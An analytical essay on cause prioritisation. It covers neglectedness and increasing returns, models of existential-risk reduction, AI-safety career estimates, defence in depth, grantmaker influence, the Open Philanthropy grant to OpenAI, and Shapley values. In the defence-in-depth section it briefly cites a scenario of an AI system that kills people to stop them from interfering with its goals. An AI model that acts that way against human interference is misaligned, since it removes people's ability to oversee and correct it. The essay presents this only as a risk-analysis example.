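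The best evidence is therefore an explanation of the neglect that is unrelated to how much good the work would do. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) lists three meanings of the word: how much promising work extra resources would make possible, how much more you care about a cause than society does, and how many people and dollars are already devoted to it. The formula uses the number of dollars, but the difference in values is more informative here. Suppose society funds a kind of prevention until the last dollar buys what it considers a dollar's worth of benefit. If you value that benefit 50 times as highly, the next dollar buys $50 worth by your standards.

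This helps less when most of a field's money comes from a few well-informed grantmakers with values similar to yours. In that case, s could be close to 1, and a project that all of them have declined is probably worse than it looks.

### When the first dollars achieve little

Cotton-Barratt warned in *Areas of endeavour* that the logarithmic approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The most neglected problems are at the beginning, where additional work may have increasing returns.

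When COVID-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. As a comment under Kwa's essay points out, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because a programme that small could never reach billions of people. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made an appreciable difference. Early funding sometimes helps by attracting more, but in this case far more than $2 million was coming anyway.

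Starting work on a smaller cause also takes groundwork. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, which seemingly nobody was working on. Anyone who starts on such a cause has to build knowledge from scratch, run an organisation staffed by beginners with no mentors, and win support for a problem people have never heard of. A funder of suicide hotlines, by contrast, can pay existing organisations to do more of what they already do. In academia, *A formalization of negelectness* suggests that researchers can specialise more as a field grows, and that universities may become more likely to teach a subject only after it passes a certain size.

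For a worked example, take an S-shaped curve that starts slowly and later becomes logarithmic. If R is total spending in millions of dollars, let the share of the problem solved be

f(R) = 0.072 × ln(1 + (R/10)²)

Solving the whole problem takes about $10 billion. Once spending is well above $10 million, each doubling solves about 10 per cent of the problem, as in Kwa's baseline. The last column below shows what someone would predict if they assumed that tractability was the same from the start.

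| Total spent so far | Share solved so far | Share solved per extra $1 million, at the margin | Prediction with constant tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.07% | 0.14% | 14% |
| $10 million | 5% | 0.72% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | 33% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| $1 billion | 66% | 0.014% | 0.014% |

The curve is steepest at $10 million. Above that, if two equally large problems both follow this curve, the next dollar does more good on the more neglected one. It does ten times as much good on a problem that has received $100 million as on one that has received $1 billion. Below $10 million, choosing the more neglected problem is a mistake. A donor who used neglectedness to choose between problems that have received $1 million and $10 million would expect her dollar to do ten times as much good on the first, but it would actually do a fifth as much.

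The size of the grant also matters. A $100,000 grant does about as much good when a problem's funding starts at $1 million as when it starts at $100 million. But a $20 million grant solves 12 per cent of the problem starting from $1 million and only 2.6 per cent starting from $100 million, because in the first case it covers the set-up costs and also pays for work on the steep part of the curve. Spreading the $20 million evenly over 20 problems that each start at $1 million would solve only about 0.2 per cent of each. A commenter on Šimčikas's essay suggests measuring neglectedness for an investment of the size you plan to make, rather than for a single dollar.

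A problem doesn't have increasing returns just because success comes all at once. *Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to problems such as eradicating a disease, where nearly all of the benefit arrives with the last step. But success also comes in a single step in the model of unknown difficulty, and there the chance of success per dollar is generally higher early on. To expect increasing returns, we need to know something that rules out success on a small budget, as we did with the COVID vaccine.

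A new cause can also use the experience and audience of an older one. When a commenter suggested that animal charities already had the expertise to help baitfish, Šimčikas agreed that their existing audience and their experience of lobbying legislators could be useful. But he thought corporate campaigns would probably fail, because they need companies whose customers care about animal welfare.

*saulius's Quick takes* gives a less hopeful view of wild animal welfare. Advocates for farmed animals already know what to aim for, such as welfare reforms, but nobody is sure which changes would be good for wild animals. Saulius concludes that the field "currently seems too neglected for us to have a huge impact right away". The uncertainty also worsens the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate whichever of many uncertain options looks best.

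### How much of the problem is within reach

Even unlimited spending on existing methods would solve only a small part of some problems. For example, nobody can currently stop a supervolcano from erupting, although governments could prepare for the failed harvests that would follow.

Suppose that solving a whole problem is worth 1,000 units of good, but existing methods could never solve more than 2 per cent of it. If doubling the budget solves 10 per cent of this workable part, it solves 0.2 per cent of the whole problem, which is worth 2 units. Someone who relied on Kwa's range would assume that doubling the budget solves at least 1 per cent of the whole problem, worth 10 units, and would overestimate its value by a factor of five or more. It is safer to count only the workable part, worth 20 units, and apply an ordinary tractability of 10 per cent to it.

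A vast problem can still be a good bet after this correction, because solving 2 per cent of it may be worth more than solving all of a smaller one. Research might also make more of the problem workable, but the chance of that has to be estimated separately. Kwa suggests that someone who wants to work on teleportation might do best to study a branch of physics that could lead to a new theory, though he thinks even this is unlikely to work.

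In some fields it is hard to tell whether an intervention helps. According to a comment under Kwa's essay, Luke Muehlhauser, an AI governance grantmaker, has said that almost all the interventions he looks into in that field are as likely to do harm as good. If that is true of a field, a small budget there is not a reason to fund its typical project, though it might be a reason to fund research into which projects help.

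### Where the problem begins and ends

The hundredfold range also allows people to raise a problem's score by describing it more broadly. Suppose a charity improves safety at ten laboratories, and its staff start calling the problem "preventing every pandemic for the next thousand years". The new problem is 1,000 times larger, but total spending is unchanged because nobody works on the added part. If tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most, the problem now looks at least ten times more pressing, even though an extra dollar still buys the same filters for the same ten laboratories.

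Using measured values in the formula would avoid this, because tractability would fall exactly as much as scale rose. Another comment under Kwa's essay gives the example of undernourishment. Fewer than 10 per cent of people are undernourished, but nobody describes the problem as more than 90 per cent solved. People tend to define problems so that most of the work remains, which makes the problems look more alike in tractability than they would under other definitions.

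A critic of Kwa's argument imagines a researcher who will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work. Today she is working both on alignment and on the small part of it she will finish by tomorrow. The two problems involve the same work and the same resources but differ hugely in scale, so their tractabilities must differ hugely too. Kwa replies that we know how long alignment takes in the example, while his range applies to problems whose difficulty we don't know. This answers the example but limits the rule, which we should use only to compare problems of roughly similar breadth that we can imagine solving.

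Defining a problem more narrowly can reveal good opportunities in a crowded field. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of producing food without sunlight, which could prevent mass starvation in a nuclear winter. This work is highly neglected, although nuclear war as a whole is less so. Suppose that the whole nuclear field receives $500 million a year, of which $5 million goes to food production. Suppose also that solving the whole problem is worth 100 units, solving the food problem is worth 20, and doubling either budget solves 10 per cent of the corresponding problem.

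Averaged over the doubling, an extra $1 million then does 0.02 units of good if it is spread across the whole field, and 0.4 units if the donor can choose to spend it on food production. Combining the scale of the whole field with the budget for food production would give 2 units, which is five times too many. 80,000 Hours warns against this kind of mismatch.

*Against neglectedness* argues that people are too quick to dismiss whole fields for not being neglected. It notes that 80,000 Hours listed the $8 billion a year that the US government spent on climate change among the arguments against working on it, whereas few entrepreneurs would be put off by a large injection of cash. In the comments, 80,000 Hours' staff reply that their considered view is that the gap between AI safety and climate change is smaller than the formula implies, but that the order stays the same.

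Money and people should also be counted separately. A staff member suggests treating a field's effective resources as the square root of its money M times its number of workers L. If returns to effective resources are logarithmic, the good done is k ln √(ML), where k is a constant, and one more worker adds k/(2L). The value of an extra worker then depends only on the number of existing workers, so a well-funded field with few workers is still neglected from a job-seeker's point of view. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, extra money makes each new worker more valuable.

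### Telling which part of the curve a problem is on

Asking the people who work on a problem what they would do with twice the budget can help show whether it is past its set-up stage. It probably is if they can name projects they had to turn down for lack of money and say what each would have achieved. On the flat early part of the curve, they would first have to train staff or work out what to aim for. There may also be nobody to ask. One commenter on Kwa's essay rejected adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors because they could find no organisation to fund. A known minimum cost far above current spending is an even clearer sign that a problem is still on the flat part of the curve.

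If each result in a field costs less than the last, returns are probably still increasing, and the field may have become a better place to give even though it looks less neglected than it did. If results are getting more expensive, or grantmakers are funding proposals they would have rejected a few years ago, returns are probably diminishing and neglectedness is a reasonable guide. When a field has spent a lot and has no partial results, a more useful test than cost trends is whether anyone can describe a plausible series of steps from today's methods to a solution.

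It also helps to find someone who considered the problem and declined to fund it. If their reason was that the benefits go to foreigners or future generations, a donor who cares about those people can discount that reason. A practical obstacle is a worse sign. The same commenter imagines an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China that donors abroad can't pay for because of rules on foreign funding. If nobody seems to have considered the problem, the first grant could pay one person to spend a few months searching for workable projects. Šimčikas thinks what people learn about a new cause in this way can outweigh its set-up costs.

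## From extra effort to a lower probability of catastrophe

A charity that hands out bed nets can count the people it protects. Someone who works on an existential risk is trying to prevent a single event, and the outcome will almost certainly be the same with or without her work. The good she does is the small amount by which she lowers the probability of catastrophe.

The vertical axis of the impact function is therefore a probability. For a single risk, every percentage point is worth the same, because lowering the probability from 50 to 49 per cent prevents a catastrophe in one case out of 100, and so does lowering it from 2 to 1 per cent. People disagree about how much a percentage point of survival is worth, but we don't need to settle this to compare two ways of reducing the same risk.

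### The risk removed by each doubling

Let E be the cumulative effort to reduce a risk, measured in researcher-years and adjusted for quality, so that a year's work by someone half as productive as the average researcher counts as half a year. Let p be the risk that remains at that level of effort. In a simple model, every doubling of E removes the same fraction r of the remaining risk.

If p and r are both 10 per cent, the next doubling lowers the risk to 9 per cent and the one after that to 8.1 per cent. Returns therefore diminish slightly faster than logarithmically. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling would remove one percentage point, so ten doublings would bring the risk to zero and an eleventh would make it negative.

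When effort grows from E to E′, it doubles log₂(E′/E) times, and the risk becomes

p × (E′/E)^(−β), where β = −ln(1 − r) ÷ ln 2

The slope of this curve at E′ = E shows how much one more researcher-year lowers the risk:

p × β ÷ E

This is the three-factor formula again, with p as the scale, β as the tractability and 1/E as the neglectedness. If r is 10 per cent, β is 0.105/0.693, or 0.152. With a remaining risk of 10 per cent and 10,000 researcher-years of effort, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.152/10,000, which is about 1.5 in a million, or roughly one chance in 660,000 that the year's work prevents a catastrophe.

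The curve has the same shape as in the Pareto version of Cotton-Barratt's model, with the remaining risk proportional to the chance that the work done isn't enough.

E has to include all the work done by the time the danger arrives, because a researcher-year today adds to that final total. If the field in the example reaches 40,000 researcher-years by then, the remaining risk will be 8.1 per cent, and each marginal researcher-year will have lowered it by about 0.3 in a million, a fifth of the earlier figure.

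### Dividing by the headcount

Suppose the same curve has held since the first researcher-year. Reaching 10,000 researcher-years took about 13.3 doublings, so the risk must have started at 0.1/0.9^13.3, or 40.6 per cent. The field would then have removed 30.6 percentage points, an average of 31 in a million per researcher-year. That average is twenty times the marginal figure, so anyone who uses it to estimate what a newcomer adds will overestimate her contribution by the same factor.

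Most of the gap between the average and marginal figures comes from the earliest work. On this curve, the first 100 researcher-years account for two thirds of the reduction, and the second researcher-year alone removes four percentage points. That is implausible for a real field, which first has to train people and work out what to study. If we start counting at the 100th researcher-year, the average is only about seven times the marginal figure. The exact factor is therefore unreliable, but the average will still be well above the marginal figure if returns have diminished for most of a field's history.

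Following the curve back to its start also helps check whether a value of r is plausible. In the table, the remaining risk stays at 10 per cent and the effort stays at 10,000 researcher-years.

| Risk removed per doubling (r) | Effect of the next researcher-year | Risk at the first researcher-year | Average divided by marginal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 in a million | 11.4% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.74 in a million | 19.8% | 13 |
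| 10% | 1.5 in a million | 40.6% | 20 |

At r = 20 per cent, the initial risk would have been 194 per cent, which is impossible. If the curve has held throughout, r can't be more than about 16 per cent in this example.

A career estimate posted on the EA Forum in 2022 used this method to find how far someone's opinions would have to change before AI safety research stopped looking valuable. It put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that outperforms very effective people at most economically useful work) at about 10 per cent within 10 years, 20 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 50. In scenarios where safety work plausibly matters, it gave the field a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people didn't intend. It then divided this chance by the expected number of people in the field.

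A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. The author accepted this and added a correction, in which each extra person contributes a fixed percentage less than the one before. The percentage depends on how much the user thinks a field half the size would achieve. If it would achieve 75 per cent as much, a newcomer adds about 27 per cent as much as the average person. The doubling model implies a larger correction, because under that model half the effort would achieve 96 per cent as much.

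Even so, the commenter expected the doubling model to give results only a bit smaller than the original ones, and the arithmetic broadly supports this. Suppose disaster is nearly certain by default, and let N be the field's total effort. Dividing a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster equally gives 0.1/N per unit of effort. With r between 5 and 10 per cent, the doubling model gives between 0.07/N and 0.15/N. The original estimate used the average, but it also assumed that the field removes much less risk than the model implies. On the 10 per cent curve, the first 10,000 researcher-years remove three quarters of the initial risk. These two differences roughly cancel. Estimating what the next doubling would achieve is safer, because the answer doesn't depend on the field's whole history.

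Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a realistic production function, which relates the people in a field to what they achieve. A researcher might be 100 times better than everyone else and still have no chance of making AI safe single-handedly, while a whole organisation might succeed. Someone who believes this might think that a doubling today removes only 1 per cent of the risk. Under the model, seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, would then remove about 7 per cent. But they might expect the right combination of 100 times as much talent to remove far more. The objection is a good reason to use r only to estimate the effect of the next doubling or two.

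### What a career estimate depends on

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), an EA Forum post by a first-year university student choosing a career, uses the doubling model from the start. It adopts deliberately sceptical inputs to find a lower limit for the value of such a career:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Risk removed per doubling of effort | 5% |
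| The field's total effort | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| The student's own effort, adjusted for quality | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share of that effort nobody else would have replaced | 30% |
| People at stake, weighted by probability | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $5,400 |

The student's effort is small because the estimate assumes that AGI arrives around 2033, leaving 3.6 working years after graduation. Each of the first two years counts as 0.3 of an average researcher-year, and the remaining time counts at a rate of 0.7 per year. These weights draw on a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15 per cent of the output. The cost per life is higher than GiveWell's figure because a child saved today might soon have been saved by AI anyway, or might die in a catastrophe.

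With these inputs, the career lowers the risk by about 19 in a billion, which is equivalent to saving 1,700 lives or donating $9 million to GiveWell's charities. The post's figure is $13.6 million. In a comment, its author puts the risk removed per doubling at 7 per cent, which would raise the result to about $13 million, so the calculator may have used 7 per cent.

The first input was wrong. The post attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. The author couldn't say where the lower number had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Replacing 0.75 with 25 per cent would make the estimated risk reduction 33 times larger.

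The evidence for r is even thinner. The post says of the effect of safety research that "nobody has measured it empirically", and takes its 5 per cent from a range of 5 to 10 per cent that an EA Forum commenter suggested only as a supposition. The commenter was apparently the same person who had corrected the 2022 estimate, so the two estimates don't support each other on this point. For anyone who finds 1 per cent more plausible, the results shrink by a factor of about five, or seven if the calculator did use 7 per cent.

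The same uncertainty affects how much a government should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how effective the spending is. If the money removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify about 0.5 per cent.

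Safety research could also do harm. One commenter on the 2026 post believes that much of it has sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. In reply, the author suggested a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent. This would reduce the expected benefit by about a fifth. Another commenter cites a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, whose default settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4 per cent chance of having no effect. If the project has an effect, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful. If good and bad effects were the same size, the expected benefit would be 40 per cent of what it would be if the project could not do harm.

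The first commenter thinks adjusting the inputs matters less than having a theory of why past work was harmful and how to avoid repeating the harm. That seems right for someone choosing what to work on, because the chance of harm depends heavily on the project, and the field's average may not apply to hers.

### Several risks at once

Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so preventing one catastrophe does no good if another happens anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

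(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Suppose there are two risks, one of 50 per cent and one of 10 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Reducing the larger risk by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.9 points, to 0.51 × 0.9, or 45.9 per cent. Reducing the smaller risk by one point raises it by only 0.5 points, to 0.5 × 0.91, or 45.5 per cent.

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* turns this into a rule for individuals. A career that lowers a risk p by an amount d multiplies humanity's chance of survival by 1 + d/(1 − p), so a person should choose the risk with the highest d/(1 − p). In the paper's example, the risk from AI is 90 per cent and the risk from biology is 10 per cent, so she would have to lower the biological risk by nine times as many percentage points as the AI risk to justify working on biology instead.

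In the doubling model, d is p × β/E, so the quantity to compare becomes

p/(1 − p) × β/E

The scale of each problem is now the odds of catastrophe instead of its probability. The two are nearly equal for small risks, such as the 0.1 per cent risk from nuclear war in Kwa's comparison, but they differ noticeably for the 30 per cent risk from AI. The ratio of AI's scale to nuclear war's therefore rises from 300 to about 430.

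Independence is a strong assumption. Reducing one risk by a percentage point reduces the total risk by one point multiplied by the probability that nothing else would have caused a catastrophe in the cases prevented. That probability depends on how the risks overlap. The next table uses the same risks of 50 and 10 per cent.

| How the risks overlap | Chance of survival | Value of a point off the 50% risk | Value of a point off the 10% risk |
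|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 40% | 1 point | 1 point |
| They are independent | 45% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| The smaller occurs only where the larger does | 50% | 0.8 points | none |

A commenter on the career model points out that many uncertainties, such as whether humanity could recover after civilisation collapsed, affect several risks at once. The author replies that our uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to our uncertainty about pandemics. This may be true of the technical questions, but both risks also depend on how well governments cooperate. Such overlap lowers the value of working on any one risk, most of all for the smaller ones.

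Estimating all the risks together also helps. One extension considered for the 2026 career estimate's calculator would add pandemics and nuclear war, partly to force users to be consistent. With a separate calculator for each cause, someone could assume each time that the other risks are low, which would make every cause look better than it is.

### Layers of defence

A single risk may also have to get past several defences before it causes extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction from the risk is

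p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that prevention fails, g the probability that response then fails too, and e the probability that resilience fails after both.

Suppose c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 10 per cent, so p is 1 per cent. Taking five percentage points off e halves p, while taking five points off g lowers it only to 0.9 per cent. Because extinction requires all the layers to fail, a point off the smallest probability lowers p the most, whereas with separate risks a point off the largest had the most effect.

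Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes by asking which of the three probabilities we could halve the most times. A probability close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. For instance, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be global, so they would spend nothing on response and invest instead in finding and deflecting asteroids and in securing food supplies.

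If every layer has a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour dividing effort among all three. Suppose the doubling model applies to each layer, and each doubling of effort lowers c by 10 per cent, and g and e by 5 per cent each. An extra researcher-year on any layer lowers p by p × β/E, using that layer's β and E. These effects are equal across layers when effort is proportional to β, so prevention should eventually receive about half of all effort, and response and resilience about a quarter each. The split doesn't depend on the sizes of c, g and e, except that β may be lower when a probability is close to 100 per cent.

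A small funder shouldn't necessarily copy this split. If the world has already put 8,000 researcher-years into prevention, 1,500 into response and 500 into resilience, the next researcher-year does about eight times as much good in resilience as in prevention. A funder who can pay for up to 1,000 researcher-years should put them all into resilience. She would need about 5,800 before adding to prevention made sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise find that spending on all three layers tends to be best only when the total budget is large. Someone who also cares about catastrophes that fall short of extinction should give prevention more weight, because it stops those as well.

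The analysis leaves out interactions between the layers. In a pandemic, traffic restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment, so a stronger response could weaken resilience.

It is also easy to underestimate g and e, the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. A deliberate adversary could anticipate people's survival plans and act against them. A shelter that would work well in a nuclear winter might therefore be of little use against one, and an estimate of e based on natural disasters would be far too low.

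Several layers can fail for the same reason. If each of the three layers fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the probability of extinction is 0.1 per cent. If a common cause also disables all three in one case out of 100, the probability rises to 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the common cause.

The deadliest accident in aviation history involved a failure of this kind on a smaller scale. After a terrorist attack at another airport, diverted planes crowded the airport on Tenerife. Because of the congestion, planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two collided on the runway. For existential risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which could make it harder for countries to cooperate on many defences at once, even without becoming global.

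They leave open whether extra effort does more good on individual risks or on such shared causes. In the three-layer example, halving the chance of the common cause lowers the probability of extinction about ten times as much as halving one layer's own failure rate. But a shared cause such as war may already receive far more effort than a specific defence, and halving its probability could take much more than ten times the effort.

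## Influence over other people's resources, and how they respond

Some people affect a risk less through their own work or money than through what they get others to do. A grantmaker, an official or a company director can redirect far more than she could ever give. We can estimate what such influence is worth by multiplying three factors:

resources redirected × gain from redirecting them × chance that you make the difference

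The official in the earlier example moves $50 million of a ministry's budget into pandemic surveillance. Suppose a dollar does three units of good there and one unit where the ministry would otherwise have spent it, a gain of two units per dollar. If the ministry had a 50 per cent chance of making this change without her and a 70 per cent chance with her, she raises the chance by 20 percentage points. Her influence is worth 50 million × 2 × 0.2, or 20 million units, about as much good as giving $6.7 million of her own money to surveillance.

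The value of this kind of influence is easy to overestimate. If the world already spends $100 million on surveillance and returns are logarithmic, the average dollar of the extra $50 million does only 81 per cent as much good as the first. The gain then falls from 2 units to about 1.4, because we still subtract all the good the money would have done elsewhere. If it would have done more good elsewhere, the gain is negative. An official who sat on the committee that made the decision also may not have made it any more likely.

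### The grantmaker's $30 million

Luke Muehlhauser, who hires AI grantmakers for Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Very few people could donate that much. But the amount moved is only the first of three factors, and the other two depend on what would happen to the money without the new hire.

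According to Muehlhauser, without her the money would usually sit in an account for another year before being granted. Suppose her grants do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the least promising grants her employer accepts. Without her, the money would go to grants of that minimum standard a year later, when a dollar does 10 per cent less good. The gain is 1.5 − 0.9, or 0.6 per dollar, so her $30 million in grants adds as much good as an extra $18 million of minimum-standard grants. If her own grants only just met the minimum standard, the gain would equal $3 million of such grants.

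Muehlhauser puts the chance of making the difference close to 1. He says that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, his organisation often ends up with one fewer grantmaker, because it routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. It had just extended its application deadline because it had received too few applications. A former grantmaker there recalls that the team rejected plausibly good proposals, or left them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them.

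One commenter found this hard to reconcile with what he saw. He could name five AI safety organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to such organisations on fairly simple grounds. He asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't do the same if this works, and whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

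Muehlhauser replied that an organisation he thinks well of can still lack money for several reasons:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from others is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the minimum standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for an assessment that nobody has time to make.

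Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. A new grantmaker couldn't help an organisation that wants other donors or falls below the standard, so a list of underfunded organisations doesn't show how much she could achieve. The commenter's example suggests that some of the waiting money could be granted quickly with a modest loss of quality. If so, hiring her would achieve less, because without her that money would still be granted rather than sit idle.

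Muehlhauser's better answer was that the new staff, at least on his team, would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating projects, which means finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder. This takes much more time per dollar than answering applications, but the gain per dollar can be much larger because the project would not otherwise exist.

In 2019, for example, his organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. The project became MATS, which now trains about 100 AI safety researchers at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. That grant would make up less than 1 per cent of a $30 million total. The funder also chose this example after it had succeeded, so we would need to know how many similar grants failed before using it to predict what a new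 grantmaker will achieve.

### A grant that may have done harm

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if world-changing AI arrived within 20 years. About a year later, OpenAI listed Karnofsky on its board with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman.

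In the formula, the resources were everything OpenAI would later control, the gain was the value of a more careful OpenAI, and the chance was one director's share in its decisions. Even a small chance could justify $30 million if OpenAI became important enough. But the grant could also speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that harm also grows with OpenAI's importance.

People disagree about how much the money mattered. One critic notes that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. This puts its total spending at about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was nearly a third of it. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, replied to a similar worry that without the grant OpenAI would only have had to raise $30 million elsewhere, at any valuation. He had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had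 seen investors pay for a good story and modest progress.

The person he was answering compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty draws have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one breakthrough. If a laboratory can already afford 300 draws, another 30 raise its chance by only about 1.3 percentage points. The harm from the grant therefore depends mostly on how easily OpenAI could have raised money elsewhere. Moskovitz, who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner, in which case the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down.

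The influence is no easier to measure. One defender of the grant would accept a race that was 0.001 per cent faster if it made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment. A critic's instinct, which he was very unsure of, was that a 0.1 per cent speed-up would be enough to outweigh that gain. Both could be right, but nobody in the discussion could measure either the speed-up or the change in focus.

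The grant may even have done more harm in other ways than through the money itself. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant's real value to OpenAI was the endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Another defender of the grant believes that people from the effective altruism movement who went to work at OpenAI sped up AI by between six months and three years, far more than the money did. He doesn't think the grant caused most of them to join, but if it caused even a hundredth of that speed-up, it sped up AI by between two and eleven days.

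Karnofsky later left the board, citing a conflict of interest because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Critics see this as proof that the seat gave Open Philanthropy little control. A defender replies that prediction markets had put a substantial probability on Altman not returning, so the seat was not obviously worthless when Open Philanthropy acquired it. The seat may also have had confidential benefits. One commenter recalls an Open Philanthropy employee mentioning positive changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing.

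Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. These ties probably helped Open Philanthropy gain influence, but they also made it harder to judge impartially what that influence was worth. A funder in this position would do well to ask someone who knows neither side to estimate its value.

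### Dividing the credit

If a grantmaker has moved $30 million, a donor has given that $30 million and researchers have done $30 million worth of work. Each of them might say that the results would not exist without them. They can all be right, but adding up their claims would count the same results more than once.

Suppose a donor, a researcher and a grantmaker contribute to a research project that does 120 units of good. The project needs both the donor's money and the researcher's work. Without the grantmaker, the donor would still have funded the researcher, but for a weaker version of the project worth 60 units. The donor and the researcher therefore each have a counterfactual impact of 120 units, and the grantmaker has one of 60. These add up to 300 units, two and a half times the good the project did.

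The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the 120 units without counting any of them twice. Imagine that the three people join one at a time, and credit each with what she adds when she joins. Then take the average over all the possible orders:

| Order of joining | Donor adds | Grantmaker adds | Researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor, grantmaker, researcher | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Donor, researcher, grantmaker | 0 | 60 | 60 |
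| Grantmaker, donor, researcher | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Grantmaker, researcher, donor | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher, donor, grantmaker | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Researcher, grantmaker, donor | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends that people maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He imagines 20 people who can either work together on a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 units alone. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so people who maximise counterfactual impact all choose it and achieve 100 units in total. The Shapley value of taking part is 5 for each person, which is less than the 10 they could each achieve alone, so people who maximise Shapley value work separately and achieve 200 in total.

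This is a good argument for people who are still making their plans. If the other 19 have already committed and can't change their minds, the twentieth person would destroy 100 units and gain 10 by leaving, so she should stay, as her counterfactual impact indicates. The mistake in the example is that all 20 people take each other's participation for granted while it is still undecided.

Shapley values can also mislead if used carelessly. Suppose the researcher in the table could do 80 units of good in another job. Her share of the project is only 50, so she might think she should leave. If she did, the world would get 80 units instead of 120. Her mistake would be to omit the other job from the calculation. If we give her 80 units whenever the full team isn't there, the donor and the grantmaker get about 13 each and her Shapley value rises to about 93, so staying is clearly better than leaving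 to do 80.

The result also depends on whom we count as one participant. In another of Sempere's examples, a state in India spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of its 10 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the share to 35 per cent. The charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one participant, but $2.20 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies, even though the reminders are the same.

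For most decisions about a job or a donation, it seems best to estimate counterfactual impact, using realistic assumptions about what other people will do. Shapley values are more useful when several funders plan together, or when organisations report their results to the same donors. A comparison of careers should at least use the same method for each, rather than crediting a grantmaker with everything her grantees achieve and a researcher with only a share of her own project.

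### Who would have taken the job

The new grantmaker had a good chance of making the difference because her post might have stayed empty. In many jobs, someone else would otherwise have done much of the work. This replaceability reduces the impact of taking a job, but rarely to zero.

Suppose you would do 100 units of good in a job and the next-best candidate would do 80. If the employer would certainly have hired her, you add 20. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the post would have stayed empty, you add 100 − 0.7 × 80, or 44. You may also have freed the other candidate to work elsewhere. If she does 30 units of good there, this adds 0.7 × 30, or 21, for a total of 65. Whether to take the job depends on how this total compares with what you would add in your best alternative.

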